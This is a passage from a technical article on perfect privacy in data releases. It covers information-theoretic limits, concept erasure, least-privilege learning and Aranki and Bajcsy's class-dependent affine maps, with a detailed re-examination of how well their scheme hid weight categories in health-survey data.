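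The number of corners can make the method impractical. With 50 values of X and two classes there are at most 1,225 to check, but with ten classes there could be about 10 billion. The designer also needs accurate probabilities. If 70% of people with high readings have the condition rather than the assumed 80%, the "middle or extreme" release leaks 0.0016 bits. Finally, the number of useful bits doesn't show which facts they convey. For example, a doctor who needs to tell high readings from low ones will get little help from "extreme".

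### Continuous data

When the private variable C and the data X are jointly Gaussian and correlated, perfect privacy makes the release useless. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that any release Z generated from X alone and independent of C must also be independent of X.

In the proof, C is a multiple of X plus a constant and independent Gaussian noise, so the adversary's distribution for C after seeing z is a blurred copy of the distribution of X given z. This blurring is reversible in principle because the Fourier transform of a Gaussian is never zero. Two releases that lead to the same beliefs about C must therefore also lead to the same beliefs about X.

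A map that can see C as well as X avoids the problem. It can subtract the part of X that C predicts and release the remainder, which is independent of C. Rassouli and Gündüz show that the remainder conveys log₂ (1/ρ) bits about X, where ρ is the size of the correlation between X and C. That is 1 bit for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.32 bits for 0.8. They also prove that when the variables take finitely many values, a map that sees both can always keep C perfectly private and still release some useful information, unless C determines X.

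The impossibility result is about a continuous private quantity, such as an exact blood pressure. The outcome can be very different when the private variable is a category and X is continuous. In another of Rassouli and Gündüz's examples, readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in one class and between 0 and 2 in the other. The digits after the decimal point follow the same distribution in both classes, so a map can publish any number of them without leaking the class. The number of useful bits has no upper limit, although the recipient never learns whether a reading was above 1. They regard this as a reason to be wary of mutual information as a measure for continuous data.

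### The most that perfect privacy can keep

When the leak is zero, the lower limit on the funnel becomes a ceiling on usefulness:

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|C)

A perfectly private release can convey no more information about X than the uncertainty about X that remains once C is known. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* examines when a map can reach this limit. Concept erasure means removing a concept, such as gender, from the lists of numbers that represent words or texts inside a machine-learning system. The paper assumes that X has finitely many values and that no value occurs in more than one class, so X determines C.

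A map can easily reach the ceiling when the classes have the same distribution apart from the names of the values. Suppose one class contains x₁ and x₂, the other contains x₃ and x₄, and all four values are equally common. A map that releases "first" for x₁ and x₃ and "second" for x₂ and x₄ conveys 1 bit about X, which equals H(X|C), and leaks nothing about the class. A recipient who already knows the class can recover X exactly, as the doctor can in Aranki and Bajcsy's scheme.

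Coban, Shkel and Telatar (2026), in *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations*, note that a map can reach the ceiling whenever X determines C, even if the classes have different distributions, and that decoys are one way to do it. The 2025 paper is therefore wrong that the ceiling is out of reach when the distributions differ. It offers an approximate method that randomly maps every class onto one common distribution. With decoys, the map releases one reading for each class, always in the same order. It puts the person's own reading in the slot for their class and fills every other slot with a random draw from that class's population. The slots look the same whichever class is real, so the release is independent of C. Anyone who knows the class can pick out the true reading, but anyone else has one candidate per class, which may not be much help in practice.

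The method's guarantee of perfect privacy depends on knowing the data's distributions. In the paper's experiments on artificial data with equal class distributions, the method reached the ceiling with no leakage. The researchers also tried to remove gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from 3,072-dimensional OpenAI text representations. They had to estimate these distributions from samples, so the guarantee no longer applied, but the method still leaked less than its competitors. They measured leakage with trained classifiers, which can underestimate it.

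Coban and colleagues then consider the general case, where a value of X may occur in several classes. They find that a map that takes only X as input can reach the ceiling only if each value of X is equally common in every class where it occurs. The class frequencies don't matter. For two classes, this requirement is also sufficient. The three-value example fails it, because a low reading has a probability of 53% among people without the condition and 13% among those with it.

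Their result for two classes also shows what the map would gain by taking C as an input. In the three-value example, the best such map usually prints the reading. But when a person without the condition has a low reading, or a person with it has a high one, the map prints "extreme" three-quarters of the time. Each of the four outputs is then as common among people with the condition as among people without it.

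| Release in the three-value example | Bits about X | Bits about C |
|---|---|---|
| X itself | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| "Middle" or "extreme", the best map that sees only X | 0.92 | 0 |
| Best map that sees X and C | 1.18 | 0 |
| Ceiling, H(X\|C) | 1.40 | 0 |

With three or more classes, equal frequencies are no longer enough to reach the ceiling. Coban and colleagues give an example with three classes and three values, where each value occurs in two classes with probability one half in each. Reaching the ceiling would require every output to represent a set containing exactly one value from each class. No such set exists, because each value occurs in only two classes and any two values share a class.

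They prove that checking whether a map can reach the ceiling is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. The difficulty comes from the number of classes. Their algorithm's running time doubles with each extra class but grows much more slowly with the number of values of X. A designer hiding a diagnosis with four categories can therefore run the check easily.

### Keeping a useful label

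So far, every bit about X has counted as useful. Often the recipient wants only a particular label, Y, and the designer may also want to keep the release short. Zhong and colleagues combine these aims:

maximise I(Z;Y) subject to I(Z;C) = 0 and I(Z;X) ≤ R

A useful solution exists when some shift in the distribution of X changes the recipient's beliefs about Y without changing the adversary's beliefs about C. If R is large enough to have no effect, the problem is again a linear programme. Otherwise, it is no longer linear or convex. Zhong and colleagues solve it with an algorithm that updates blocks of unknowns in turn and gradually forces them to agree. They prove that the algorithm converges, but only to a point that approximately satisfies the conditions for a local optimum.

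Zhong and colleagues use a test case with four equally likely values of X, grouped in two pairs, where the private variable identifies only the pair. The label Y is positive with probability 0.4 or 0.2 in one pair and 0.3 or 0.1 in the other. The best private release indicates whether X is the first or second member of its pair. It keeps 0.039 of the 0.050 bits that X holds about Y, a little over three-quarters, because the label probabilities differ more within each pair than between the pairs. As the researchers relaxed the limit R, the algorithm approached this value, and the measured leak stayed at the level of rounding error.

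### Hiding everything except the label

All of these results protect one class that the designer has named, but some researchers have hoped for a representation of the data that serves its intended task and reveals nothing else. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this is possible when users send data to an online machine-learning service. For example, a user might send a processed face image so that the service can check their identity, but not want it to infer their race or gender.

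The name comes from the least-privilege principle in computer security, under which a program should have only the access it needs for its job. Stadler and colleagues adapt this principle by treating the ability to infer an attribute as a form of access. A service must at least learn the label Y, so it must also learn whatever can be inferred from Y about other attributes. They call this unavoidable disclosure the fundamental leakage and measure it by how well an adversary could guess an attribute from Y alone.

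Their definition then limits what Z adds. A map satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute U of a record,

Pr[correct guess of U from Z and Y] ≤ 2^γ · Pr[correct guess of U from Y]

When γ = 0, someone who already knows the label gains nothing from the release. Task-conditional leakage is what Z reveals about one named attribute to someone who knows the label, that is, the leakage among records that share a label. The definition limits this leakage for all attributes at once.

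Their main theorem assumes that labels are always somewhat uncertain: whatever the record, every label has some chance of being correct. This is reasonable for a subjective label such as "attractive", or when the people who assign labels make mistakes. Under this assumption, no map can satisfy the principle with parameter γ and also have

I(Z;Y) > γ

The theorem also holds if I(Z;Y) is replaced by log₂ of the factor by which Z improves the accuracy of guessing Y. Any release helps an adversary infer some attribute at least as much as it helps with the task.

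The proof is short. The smallest γ that a map can satisfy is its maximal leakage about the record, given the label:

log₂ max_y Σ_z max_x p(z|x)

where the inner maximum covers only the records that could have label y. Because any record could have any label, knowing the label rules out no records. The label can thus be dropped from the formula, which leaves the ordinary maximal leakage from X to Z. By the data-processing inequality, Z cannot leak less about X than it does about Y, and maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information. So γ is at least I(Z;Y).

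### How much the theorem rules out

The attribute in the theorem may be one that nobody cares about. Suppose that a yes-or-no label is positive for 90% of records in one half of the population and 10% in the other, and that the release contains only the best guess at the label, which is right 90% of the time. The theorem then implies that some attribute becomes at least 1.8 times as easy to guess as it was from the true label alone.

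One such attribute divides the records with each label into a million equally likely pieces, each containing records from only one half. The release raises the chance of guessing the right piece from one in a million to two in a million. A more meaningful attribute is which half the record came from, and the release raises the chance of guessing that from 90% to 100%. Even a service that receives only a predicted label therefore breaks the principle, and it is hard to see how a prediction service could receive less.

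Stadler and colleagues also prove that a map satisfying local differential privacy at level ε, in bits, satisfies the least-privilege principle with γ = ε. They conclude that replacing local differential privacy with the principle cannot reduce the loss of usefulness. This goes further than the proof, which shows only that both definitions place the same upper limit on usefulness. A map can come closer to that limit under least privilege. When X almost determines which of two equally common labels applies, a limit of 0.85 bits allows about 90% accuracy under least privilege but only 64% under local differential privacy. Least privilege is also a weaker guarantee, because it limits an adversary's average success rather than what any single release can reveal.

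### Tests on faces, incomes and hospital records

The theorem leaves open whether representations leak attributes that people care about, so Stadler and colleagues tested this on 13,143 face images with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "heavy makeup". They chose 12 of these attributes, trained a neural network to predict one, and had an adversary try to infer each of the others. The adversary passed 2,629 labelled images of its own through the network and trained a classifier on the last layer's output together with the task label. A second adversary saw only the task label, to measure the fundamental leakage. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

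Fundamental leakage was sometimes unwelcome. The labels "attractive" and "male" had a correlation of −0.31, so knowing the first slightly improved guesses about the second. A user who agrees to an attractiveness score may not expect it to help others guess their gender.

The representations revealed more: for all 12 tasks, the adversary's gain on at least one other attribute was larger than the network's gain on its own task. Both gains were measured as log₂ of the improvement in accuracy over the relevant baseline. Representations from a network trained to recognise smiling helped to identify white people, and those from one trained to recognise oval faces revealed gender. The comparison is less alarming where a network was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label, because even a small gain for the adversary would then be larger than the network's.

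Stadler and colleagues next trained each network to hide the attribute it had leaked most. Leakage of that attribute fell, but in every case the adversary could find another attribute for which the adversary's gain exceeded the network's. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect.

Other data gave similar results. In a network trained to predict income while hiding personal information, the adversary's gain exceeded the network's for two of the four attributes tested (age, education, race and sex). The pattern also appeared in a different type of network trained on records from a set of 5.2 million Texas hospital stays, and in the updates that users send when they train a shared model without uploading their data. These experiments cover only a few methods of hiding attributes, but they show that real attributes can leak as well as artificial ones.

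### Certain labels and single classes

The theorem does not apply if X fully determines the label. The user's device can then compute Y, such as a weight category from height and weight, and send only that, which satisfies the principle with γ = 0. The service may still infer other conditions from the category, which is its fundamental leakage, but it learns nothing further. Stadler and colleagues leave open what is possible between this case and fully uncertain labels. They also suggest that limiting the definition to attributes an adversary could feasibly identify might allow a better trade-off, although the definition would then no longer guarantee that nothing else is revealed.

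The theorem also does not rule out protecting one chosen class, since it implies only that some attribute must leak. The "middle or extreme" release hides its class perfectly, however much it reveals about other things. The limit here depends on how the private class C is related to the label Y. A perfectly private release can convey at most H(Y|C) bits about Y, by the same argument that gives the ceiling for X. If the class and the label are each split evenly between two values and match for 90% of people, the release can convey at most 0.47 of the label's 1 bit.

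A designer can protect several attributes by treating every combination of them as a separate class, but the number of classes grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes can produce as many as 1,024 classes, so X may need more than 1,024 possible values before a perfectly private release is certain to exist. Each added attribute can also lower the upper limit H(X|C), which reaches zero once the protected attributes together determine X.

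## Affine maps for a recipient who already knows the class

In Aranki and Bajcsy's scheme, Private Disclosure of Information, the doctor can use the patient's weight category to undo the release map. Perfect privacy is therefore possible without the doctor losing any data. For some kinds of reading, an affine map, which multiplies the reading by a matrix and adds a shift, is enough for perfect privacy.

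### The scheme and its objective

Write R_c for the invertible function that patients in class c apply, so that a reading x becomes the message

z = R_c(x)

The functions involve no randomness. Because each message names its sender, S, the eavesdropper starts with a belief p(c|s) about that patient, and the designer chooses the functions that minimise

I(Z;C|S)

This is the mutual information between message and class for a given sender, averaged over senders. Every permitted map is equally useful to the doctor, so the designer can focus on leakage.

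### When a message reveals nothing

Aranki and Bajcsy's main theorem gives a condition for perfect privacy. Suppose that, for each sender, messages have the same distribution whichever class the sender belongs to. In symbols, there is a function f with

p(z|c,s) = f(z,s) for every class c

Then the eavesdropper learns nothing about the class. The proof has two steps. First, average over the classes to find how likely a message is overall:

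p(z|s) = Σ p(z|c,s) p(c|s) = f(z,s) Σ p(c|s) = f(z,s)

The last sum is 1 because the sender must belong to some class. Then apply Bayes' rule:

p(c|z,s) = p(z|c,s) p(c|s) / p(z|s) = p(c|s)

The eavesdropper's belief after seeing the message is the same as before, so I(Z;C|S) is zero, its lowest possible value.

The proof does not depend on the values of p(c|s), so the same map works against a stranger and against someone who is already 90% sure of the patient's category. The designer therefore does not need to model what each eavesdropper believes, which Aranki and Bajcsy describe as generally a hard problem.

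The condition must hold for each sender separately. In their examples, Aranki and Bajcsy assume that every patient in a class has the same distribution of readings, but a real patient's weight stays close to one value. An eavesdropper who knows roughly what someone weighs has information about X as well as about C, and the examples do not account for this.

### Gaussian readings and other exact cases

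If the readings in each class are Gaussian, with mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c, this map meets the condition:

z = Σ_c^(−1/2) (x − μ_c)

Subtracting the class mean centres every class at zero. The matrix Σ_c^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the covariance, then removes the correlations between measurements and gives each one a variance of 1. The covariance of Z within class c is

Σ_c^(−1/2) Σ_c Σ_c^(−1/2) = I

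where I is the identity matrix. An affine map of a Gaussian variable is still Gaussian, and its mean and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution completely. Every class therefore produces messages with the same distribution.

Suppose patients fall into two equally common classes whose weights are Gaussian, with means of 60 kg and 90 kg and a standard deviation of 10 kg in each. An eavesdropper who sees the raw weights should guess the heavier class whenever the reading is above 75 kg. That threshold is 1.5 standard deviations from each mean, so the guess is right 93.3% of the time, and the leak is 0.76 bits. With the map, patients in the lighter class send (x − 60)/10 and those in the heavier class send (x − 90)/10. The messages follow the standard Gaussian distribution in both classes, so the best guess is right 50% of the time and the leak is zero.

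A patient in the lighter class who weighs 80 kg sends 2. The doctor computes 60 + 10 × 2 = 80. To the eavesdropper, the message could equally well mean 80 kg in the lighter class or 110 kg in the heavier one. A doctor who assumed the wrong class would also read 110 kg, and nothing in the message would reveal the mistake. Aranki and Bajcsy leave recipients who are unsure of the class to future work.

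They list three more distributions for which a simple map hides the class exactly:

| Readings in class c | Map | Messages from every class |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean μ_c, covariance Σ_c | Σ_c^(−1/2)(x − μ_c) | Gaussian, mean 0, covariance I |
| Exponential, rate λ_c | λ_c x | Exponential, rate 1 |
| Gamma, shape k, scale θ_c | x/θ_c | Gamma, shape k, scale 1 |
| Uniform between a_c and b_c | (x − a_c)/(b_c − a_c) | Uniform between 0 and 1 |

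In each row the classes differ only in position and scale, the properties an affine map can change. For the gamma distribution, for example, the result requires k, which controls how skewed the distribution is, to be the same in every class.

### Searching among affine maps

Real readings rarely follow any of these distributions exactly, so the designer has to search for a good map. A search over all invertible functions would have no natural place to start. Aranki and Bajcsy restrict it to affine maps, with one invertible matrix A_c and one shift b_c for each class:

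z = A_c (x − b_c)

For two measurements, each class's map has a matrix with four entries and a shift with two, so four classes need 24 numbers. The designer can reduce this to 18 without losing anything by fixing one class's map to the identity, so that patients in that class send their readings unchanged. If the designer applied one further invertible affine map to every message, whatever the class, the eavesdropper could reverse it, so the leak would stay the same. The designer can always choose that further map to cancel the map of one class.

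The problem remains non-convex. In the two-class example, suppose patients in the lighter class send their weight unchanged. Patients in the heavier class can send either x − 30 or 150 − x, and both maps hide the class perfectly. Averaging the two maps gives 60 for everyone in the heavier class, which the doctor cannot decode and would give the class away.

Aranki and Bajcsy's software, a toolbox for the programming language MATLAB, searches as follows:

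1. Divide the range of possible readings into a grid of cells, and count the share of each class's records in each cell. This histogram estimates p(x|c), and the class sizes give p(c).
2. For a candidate set of matrices and shifts, work out where the maps send each class's readings. This gives an estimate of p(z|c).
3. Calculate I(Z;C) from p(z|c) and p(c).
4. Improve the candidates with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps many candidates at once, favours those with the smallest leak, and makes new ones by combining the numbers of two candidates (crossover) or changing some at random (mutation).

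A genetic algorithm can escape some poor solutions that would trap a method limited to small improvements, but it is not guaranteed to find the best map.

The toolbox ignores who sent each record, so it minimises I(Z;C) rather than I(Z;C|S). This amounts to assuming that the eavesdropper holds the same beliefs about every patient and that readings depend on the class but not on the person. Under the exact maps, the eavesdropper's beliefs do not affect privacy. Aranki and Bajcsy say that further study is needed of how much the simplification reduces privacy when the map is imperfect.

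The histogram limits the method to a few measurements. In code from a May 2015 talk, Aranki and Bajcsy divide body mass index (BMI) into steps of 2 from 0 to 60, and weight into steps of 5 kg from 0 to 180, which gives 30 × 36 = 1,080 cells for each class. Three more measurements with 30 steps each would raise the number to about 29 million, far more than the number of patients at any clinic. The Gaussian formula avoids this growth because, with five measurements, it needs only 5 means and 15 variances and covariances per class. As a compromise, Aranki and Bajcsy suggest that future work model each class as a mixture of simple distributions.

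### Scaling each measurement separately

The code from the talk also searches a smaller family than the one in the paper. It gives each measurement its own positive scale and a shift but never mixes measurements, so it has 12 free numbers instead of 18. Such a map can match the mean and variance of each measurement across classes, but it leaves the correlation between BMI and weight in each class unchanged. If that correlation differs between classes, an eavesdropper can use the difference.

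Research on brain scans suggests how much this can matter. Researchers who pool scans from several hospitals adjust each scan according to its site to remove traces of the scanner. In effect, they apply a class-dependent map, with the site as the class. Chen, Beer and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data*, tested two such adjustments on scans of 505 people, using the thickness of the cortex in 62 brain regions. They then trained a classifier to recognise Siemens scans and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random Siemens scan higher than a random scan from another manufacturer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

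Adjusting the mean and variance of each measurement lowered the AUC from 0.89 on the original data to 0.66. Adjusting the covariances as well lowered it to 0.46, which is close to chance. In this case, most of the class information that the simpler adjustment missed was in the correlations, so a designer has good reason to use the full matrices.

### What matching means and covariances leaves behind

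Even with full matrices, an affine map can give every class the same mean and covariance without making the distributions the same. Suppose the 90 kg class is still Gaussian, but weights in the 60 kg class are spread evenly between 42.7 and 77.3 kg. The means and standard deviations are the same as before, so the designer might use the same two formulas. Messages from the 90 kg class would then follow a bell curve, while those from the 60 kg class would be spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. The eavesdropper's best guess would be right 60% of the time, and the leak would be about 0.07 bits. Messages outside that range could come only from the 90 kg class, so about 8% of its patients would reveal their class. A different scale might reduce the leak, but no affine map can turn a flat distribution into a bell curve.

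An affine map can sometimes correct a difference in shape that the Gaussian formula misses. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) describes two classes that differ along one measurement. In one class, three-quarters of the values lie near −0.5 and a quarter near 1.5. The other class is the mirror image, with three-quarters near 0.5 and a quarter near −1.5. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.8, so the Gaussian formula treats them identically and hides nothing. If the classes are equally common, an adversary can still guess the class correctly about 98% of the time. Multiplying one class's values by −1, which is an affine map, would make the distributions identical. A search that minimises I(Z;C) directly can find this map, unless the software allows only positive scales, as the code from the talk does.

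Equal means and covariances offer some protection. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, prove that when all classes have the same mean and covariance, no quadratic predictor (one that uses only the measurements, their squares and their pairwise products) can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for log-loss and other convex losses. They also derive the class-dependent affine maps that equalise the means and covariances while changing the data as little as possible. The doctor would not need the change to be small, since they reverse the map anyway.

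Quirke and Belrose then applied their maps to labelled images and trained neural networks to predict the class from the edited images. Simple networks usually learned more slowly than on the original images. ConvNeXt, a modern image-recognition network, also learned slowly at first on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. But after about 16 passes through the data its errors fell sharply, and it finished with a lower loss than when trained on unedited images. In one version of the test, a measure of how hard the classes were to learn fell from 5.09 on unedited images to 1.67 on edited ones.

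The likely reason is that pixel values have a fixed range. The possible images therefore fill a box with one dimension per pixel, and each class's map stretches and tilts that box differently. A powerful enough network can learn to tell the transformed boxes apart, so a class-dependent map can add class information even while it removes every difference in mean and covariance between classes.

Matching moments also did not fully hide the class in the brain-scan data. In *DeepResBat*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell which of two research datasets a scan came from, using the volumes of 108 brain regions. They tested it on equal numbers of similar participants from each dataset, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was always right on the original data. After Chen and colleagues' adjustment of means, variances and covariances, it was still right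 67% of the time for one pair of datasets and 74% for another. This may be partly because the adjustment matches covariances only approximately. Neural-network methods that can also change the shape of the distribution reduced the classifier's accuracy to between 56% and 61%.

### Using each class's own distribution

For a single continuous measurement, there is an invertible map that hides the class whatever the shapes. It uses the cumulative distribution function F_c(x), the share of class c with readings of x or less. The patient sends

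z = F_c(x)

which is their percentile within their own class. By definition, 30% of each class falls at or below its 30th percentile, and the same is true of every other percentile. Messages from every class are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the main theorem applies. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, use the same property to give one set of data the distribution of another.

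In the example with one flat class and one bell-shaped class, a 60 kg patient in the lighter class and a 90 kg patient in the heavier class would both send 0.5. The doctor then looks up the median of the patient's class. But the designer has to know the whole distribution of each class, and errors in the estimated percentiles can leak information.

Converting each measurement separately leaves the relationships between them largely intact, so it is not enough when there are several. When Belrose and colleagues adjusted every pixel in a photograph of a Pekinese dog to follow that pixel's distribution in photographs of goldfish, the result was slightly reddish but still obviously a dog. An exact map has to convert the measurements in order, replacing the first with its percentile within the class, the second with its percentile among members of the class who share the first value, and so on.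 Each step needs a more detailed distribution than the last, and the designer soon lacks the data to estimate it.

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, learn flexible invertible maps instead. A normalising flow is a chain of simple invertible functions, chosen so that a computer can calculate exactly how likely each output is. They train one flow for each of two classes, with the aim of making the two output distributions alike. The best possible adversary compares the two probabilities for each output and picks the class with the larger one. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy is

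(1 + Δ)/2

where Δ is the statistical distance between the output distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. In a test on health records, the flows reduced Δ from 0.99 to 0.31, which lowers the adversary's best accuracy from 99.5% to 65.5%.

This limit covers every adversary, including those the designer did not train, but it depends on the estimated distributions of the original data. If the estimate for each class is within ε/2 of the truth, measured by the same kind of distance, the true Δ can exceed the calculated one by at most ε.

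Balunović and colleagues intend their releases for recipients who do not know the class, and one of their examples shows why the choice of map matters for them. One class has clusters of points at (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the other has clusters at (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The useful label is positive when both coordinates have the same sign. Subtracting each class's mean would hide the class, but the positive points would be on the right in one class and on the left in the other. Reversing both signs in the second class hides the class equally well and puts all the positive points on the right. Aranki and Bajcsy's doctor, who knows the class, could infer the label from the data produced by either map, but a recipient who does not know the class could infer it only from the second.

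### Discrete readings

When the readings are discrete, an invertible map may be unable to hide the class fully. Suppose a test has two possible results, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in one class and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other. A fixed invertible map can only rename the results. After any renaming, the first class still has a message with probability 0.9, and the second class has no message with that probability. The two distributions therefore cannot match, and the message must leak some information about the class.

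Balunović and colleagues prove that the best renaming for two classes sorts the values of each class by probability and gives the same name to values of the same rank. Here that pairs 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.1 with 0.4, so Δ is 0.3. With equally common classes, the adversary is right 65% of the time, and the leak is 0.09 bits. The opposite pairing would raise the adversary's accuracy to 75%.

Sorting works better with many values, because close matches are more likely. Balunović and colleagues used a version of it on census records they had divided into categories. They calculated that, under their estimated distributions, no adversary could identify the sensitive class more than 61.12% of the time. A neural network they trained as an adversary reached 59.56%.

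Randomness removes the problem entirely. Decoys are one way to use it, since a recipient who knows the class can pick out the true reading. The functional representation lemma, from which Coban and colleagues start, guarantees that a release of this kind always exists. In the two-result example, three messages are enough:

| Message | Probability in either class | Meaning in the first class | Meaning in the second class |
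|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | First result | First result |
| B | 0.3 | First result | Second result |
| C | 0.1 | Second result | Second result |

A patient in the first class who gets the first result sends A two-thirds of the time and B otherwise. A patient in the second class who gets the second result sends B three-quarters of the time and C otherwise. All other patients have only one message to send. Each message is equally likely in both classes, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about the class, and the doctor can still decode every message.

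The same idea works for rounded continuous measurements. Many patients may share a recorded weight of 70 kg, which covers a range of percentiles within the class. Each can send a random percentile from that range. Aranki and Bajcsy's scheme does not include this option because its maps give each reading exactly one message.

### The test on weight records

Aranki and Bajcsy tested their scheme on 3,355 records of people aged 19 or under from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. The data to be sent were each person's weight and BMI, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The private class was one of four weight categories. For this age group, the categories depend on how a person's BMI compares with that of others of the same age and sex:

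| Category | BMI percentile |
|---|---|
| Underweight | Below 5 |
| Healthy weight | 5 to below 85 |
| Overweight | 85 to below 95 |
| Obese | 95 or above |

The messages did not include age, so even the original data did not determine the category completely.

The researchers used 1,371 records for training and the other 1,984 for testing. Their adversary consisted of three support vector machines, which are classifiers that can learn curved boundaries between groups. The first separated underweight people from everyone else, the second separated the two lighter categories from the two heavier ones, and the third separated obese people from the rest. The three classifiers then voted on each person's category. On the original test data, the vote was correct 88.31% of the time.

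They fitted the affine maps using only the training records, with the map for the underweight class fixed to the identity. They then applied the maps to both sets and trained three new classifiers on the transformed data. This is a stronger test than reusing the old classifiers, which were trained on the untransformed data. The retrained attacker was right 66.03% of the time, although it still recognised underweight people about as well as before. Always guessing "healthy weight" would have been right 64.01% of the time, so the attacker's overall advantage over that guess fell from about 24 percentage points to 2.

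## Rechecking the health-data test of class-dependent maps

Overall accuracy mostly reflects the largest group, so the attacker's small gain over always guessing "healthy weight" (66.03% versus 64.01%) does not establish that it learned almost nothing. Aranki and Bajcsy also publish tables of how many people from each true category the attacker assigned to each predicted one, and these counts show that the maps hid some groups better than others.

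The paper misprints the baseline as 1270/1948. The test set has 1,984 people, so the fraction should be 1,270/1,984, which equals 64.01%.

### Results for each category

Comparing an attack with a baseline is a sensible first step. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes an attack on census data that seemed to reveal people's race and ethnicity. Assigning people the majority race or ethnicity did just as well, so by that standard the attack demonstrated no vulnerability. But when one class is much larger than the others, the same comparison can make a real leak look negligible.

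The counts below come from Aranki and Bajcsy's tables. The paper does not give the percentages. Each percentage is the count divided by the number of people in the category.

| True category | People in test set | Recognised from original data | Recognised from transformed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 61 | 47 (77%) | 48 (79%) |
| Healthy weight | 1,270 | 1,203 (95%) | 1,217 (96%) |
| Overweight | 297 | 194 (65%) | 13 (4%) |
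| Obese | 356 | 308 (87%) | 32 (9%) |

The maps hid the weight class of most overweight and obese people. The attacker labelled 290 of the 356 obese people as healthy. But it recognised underweight people about as often as before, correctly identifying one more. The test set had only 61 underweight people, so that difference is too small to be meaningful, and the true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 87%.

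The attacker classified 1,310 people correctly, 40 more than the baseline, which guesses that everyone is healthy. It correctly identified 93 people in the other three categories but misclassified 53 healthy people. With each category weighted equally, its average recognition rate fell from 81% to 47%. The baseline scores 25% on this measure because it recognises all the healthy people and nobody else.

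A patient might also ask how much an adversary should believe the attacker's label. The same counts give the answer:

| Label from the attacker | People given the label | Share who belong to the category | Share of the category in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 75 | 64% | 3% |
| Healthy weight | 1,796 | 68% | 64% |
| Overweight | 67 | 19% | 15% |
| Obese | 46 | 70% | 18% |

The "underweight" label raises the probability that someone is underweight from 3% to 64%, a factor of about 21. This is a pointwise leakage of 4.4 bits, close to the maximum of 5.0 bits for such a rare class. The "obese" label is also informative, although the attacker seldom used it.

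Mutual information shows the remaining leak more clearly than accuracy does. The category has an entropy of 1.42 bits in the test set. The attacker's labels contained about 0.87 bits of information about the category before the transformation and 0.14 bits afterwards. About three-quarters of the remaining 0.14 bits concern whether someone is underweight. Since the attacker computes its labels from the released data, the data-processing inequality implies that the data leak at least as much, apart from sampling error.

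### Why underweight people stand out

Aranki and Bajcsy attribute the failure to a shortage of data. Only 126 of the 3,355 people were underweight, and a histogram needs many records to estimate a distribution. The test set included 61 of the 126, so the software had 65 to learn the distribution of underweight readings from. The code from their talk uses a grid of 1,080 cells, most of which would have been empty for this class.

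The objective may also have contributed. Mutual information is an average, so a group containing 3% of people has little effect on it. Identifying every underweight person with certainty would account for only 0.2 of the 1.42 bits. A search that starts with poor maps can reduce the total much more by mixing the three larger groups. A designer who wants to protect a rare class should check it separately or give it more weight in the objective.

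Plots in Aranki and Bajcsy's talk suggest how the attacker succeeded. The axes for the transformed data run up to 250 for BMI and 1,000 for weight. Underweight people send their true readings, so their messages all lie in one small corner of the plot. The search could have left those readings unchanged and still hidden underweight people better by finding maps that put more of the other groups' messages in the same corner.

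### One message decoded four ways

To illustrate the privacy of their scheme, Aranki and Bajcsy pick a transformed message at random, (77.17, 296.45), and decode it with the maps for three categories. Each result is a believable BMI and weight for its category, which they present as evidence that the message is ambiguous. They do not show the underweight decoding, but the underweight map leaves readings unchanged, so that decoding is also (77.17, 296.45).

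The paper doesn't consider height either, although the decoded BMI and weight determine it:

height = √(weight / BMI)

| Assumed category | Decoded BMI | Decoded weight | Implied height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 77.17 | 296.45 kg | 1.96 m |
| Healthy weight | 21 | 53.8 kg | 1.60 m |
| Overweight | 25.12 | 62.4 kg | 1.58 m |
| Obese | 30.42 | 69.08 kg | 1.51 m |

Nobody with a BMI of 77 is underweight, so the message rules out that category for any eavesdropper.

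The other three decodings imply different heights. An eavesdropper who knows the sender's height to within a centimetre can pick the right category. Someone who knows only that the sender is between 1.55 and 1.65 m tall can still rule out "obese". Height is rarely secret, since classmates, neighbours and anyone with a school photograph may be able to estimate it well.

The decimals in the decoded numbers could reveal the category even to a stranger. The CDC, the US public health agency that publishes the survey, rounded BMI to one decimal place in a closely related file from 2012. If the file Aranki and Bajcsy used is rounded the same way, no real record has a BMI of 25.12 or 30.42, and only the healthy-weight decoding, 21, could be genuine.

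This weakness would affect most messages. The correct map always returns a properly rounded BMI, while a wrong map does so only by chance, about one time in ten if the eavesdropper can check the second decimal. The attacker in the experiment was not designed to look for this, and its support vector machines draw smooth boundaries that cannot separate values by differences as small as the second decimal. An eavesdropper who decodes each message four times and checks the decimals might identify the category much more often than the reported 66.03%.

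A simple repair is for the patient's device to add a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to the BMI, and adjust the weight similarly, before applying the map. Every decoding then has stray decimals, and the doctor recovers the true reading by rounding. This repair does not address height.

### Knowledge about the class and knowledge about the reading

Aranki and Bajcsy say their theorem protects patients from any adversary "regardless of her auxiliary knowledge", but they use "auxiliary knowledge" to mean only p(c|s), the adversary's belief about the sender's class before the message arrives. These problems therefore don't contradict the theorem.

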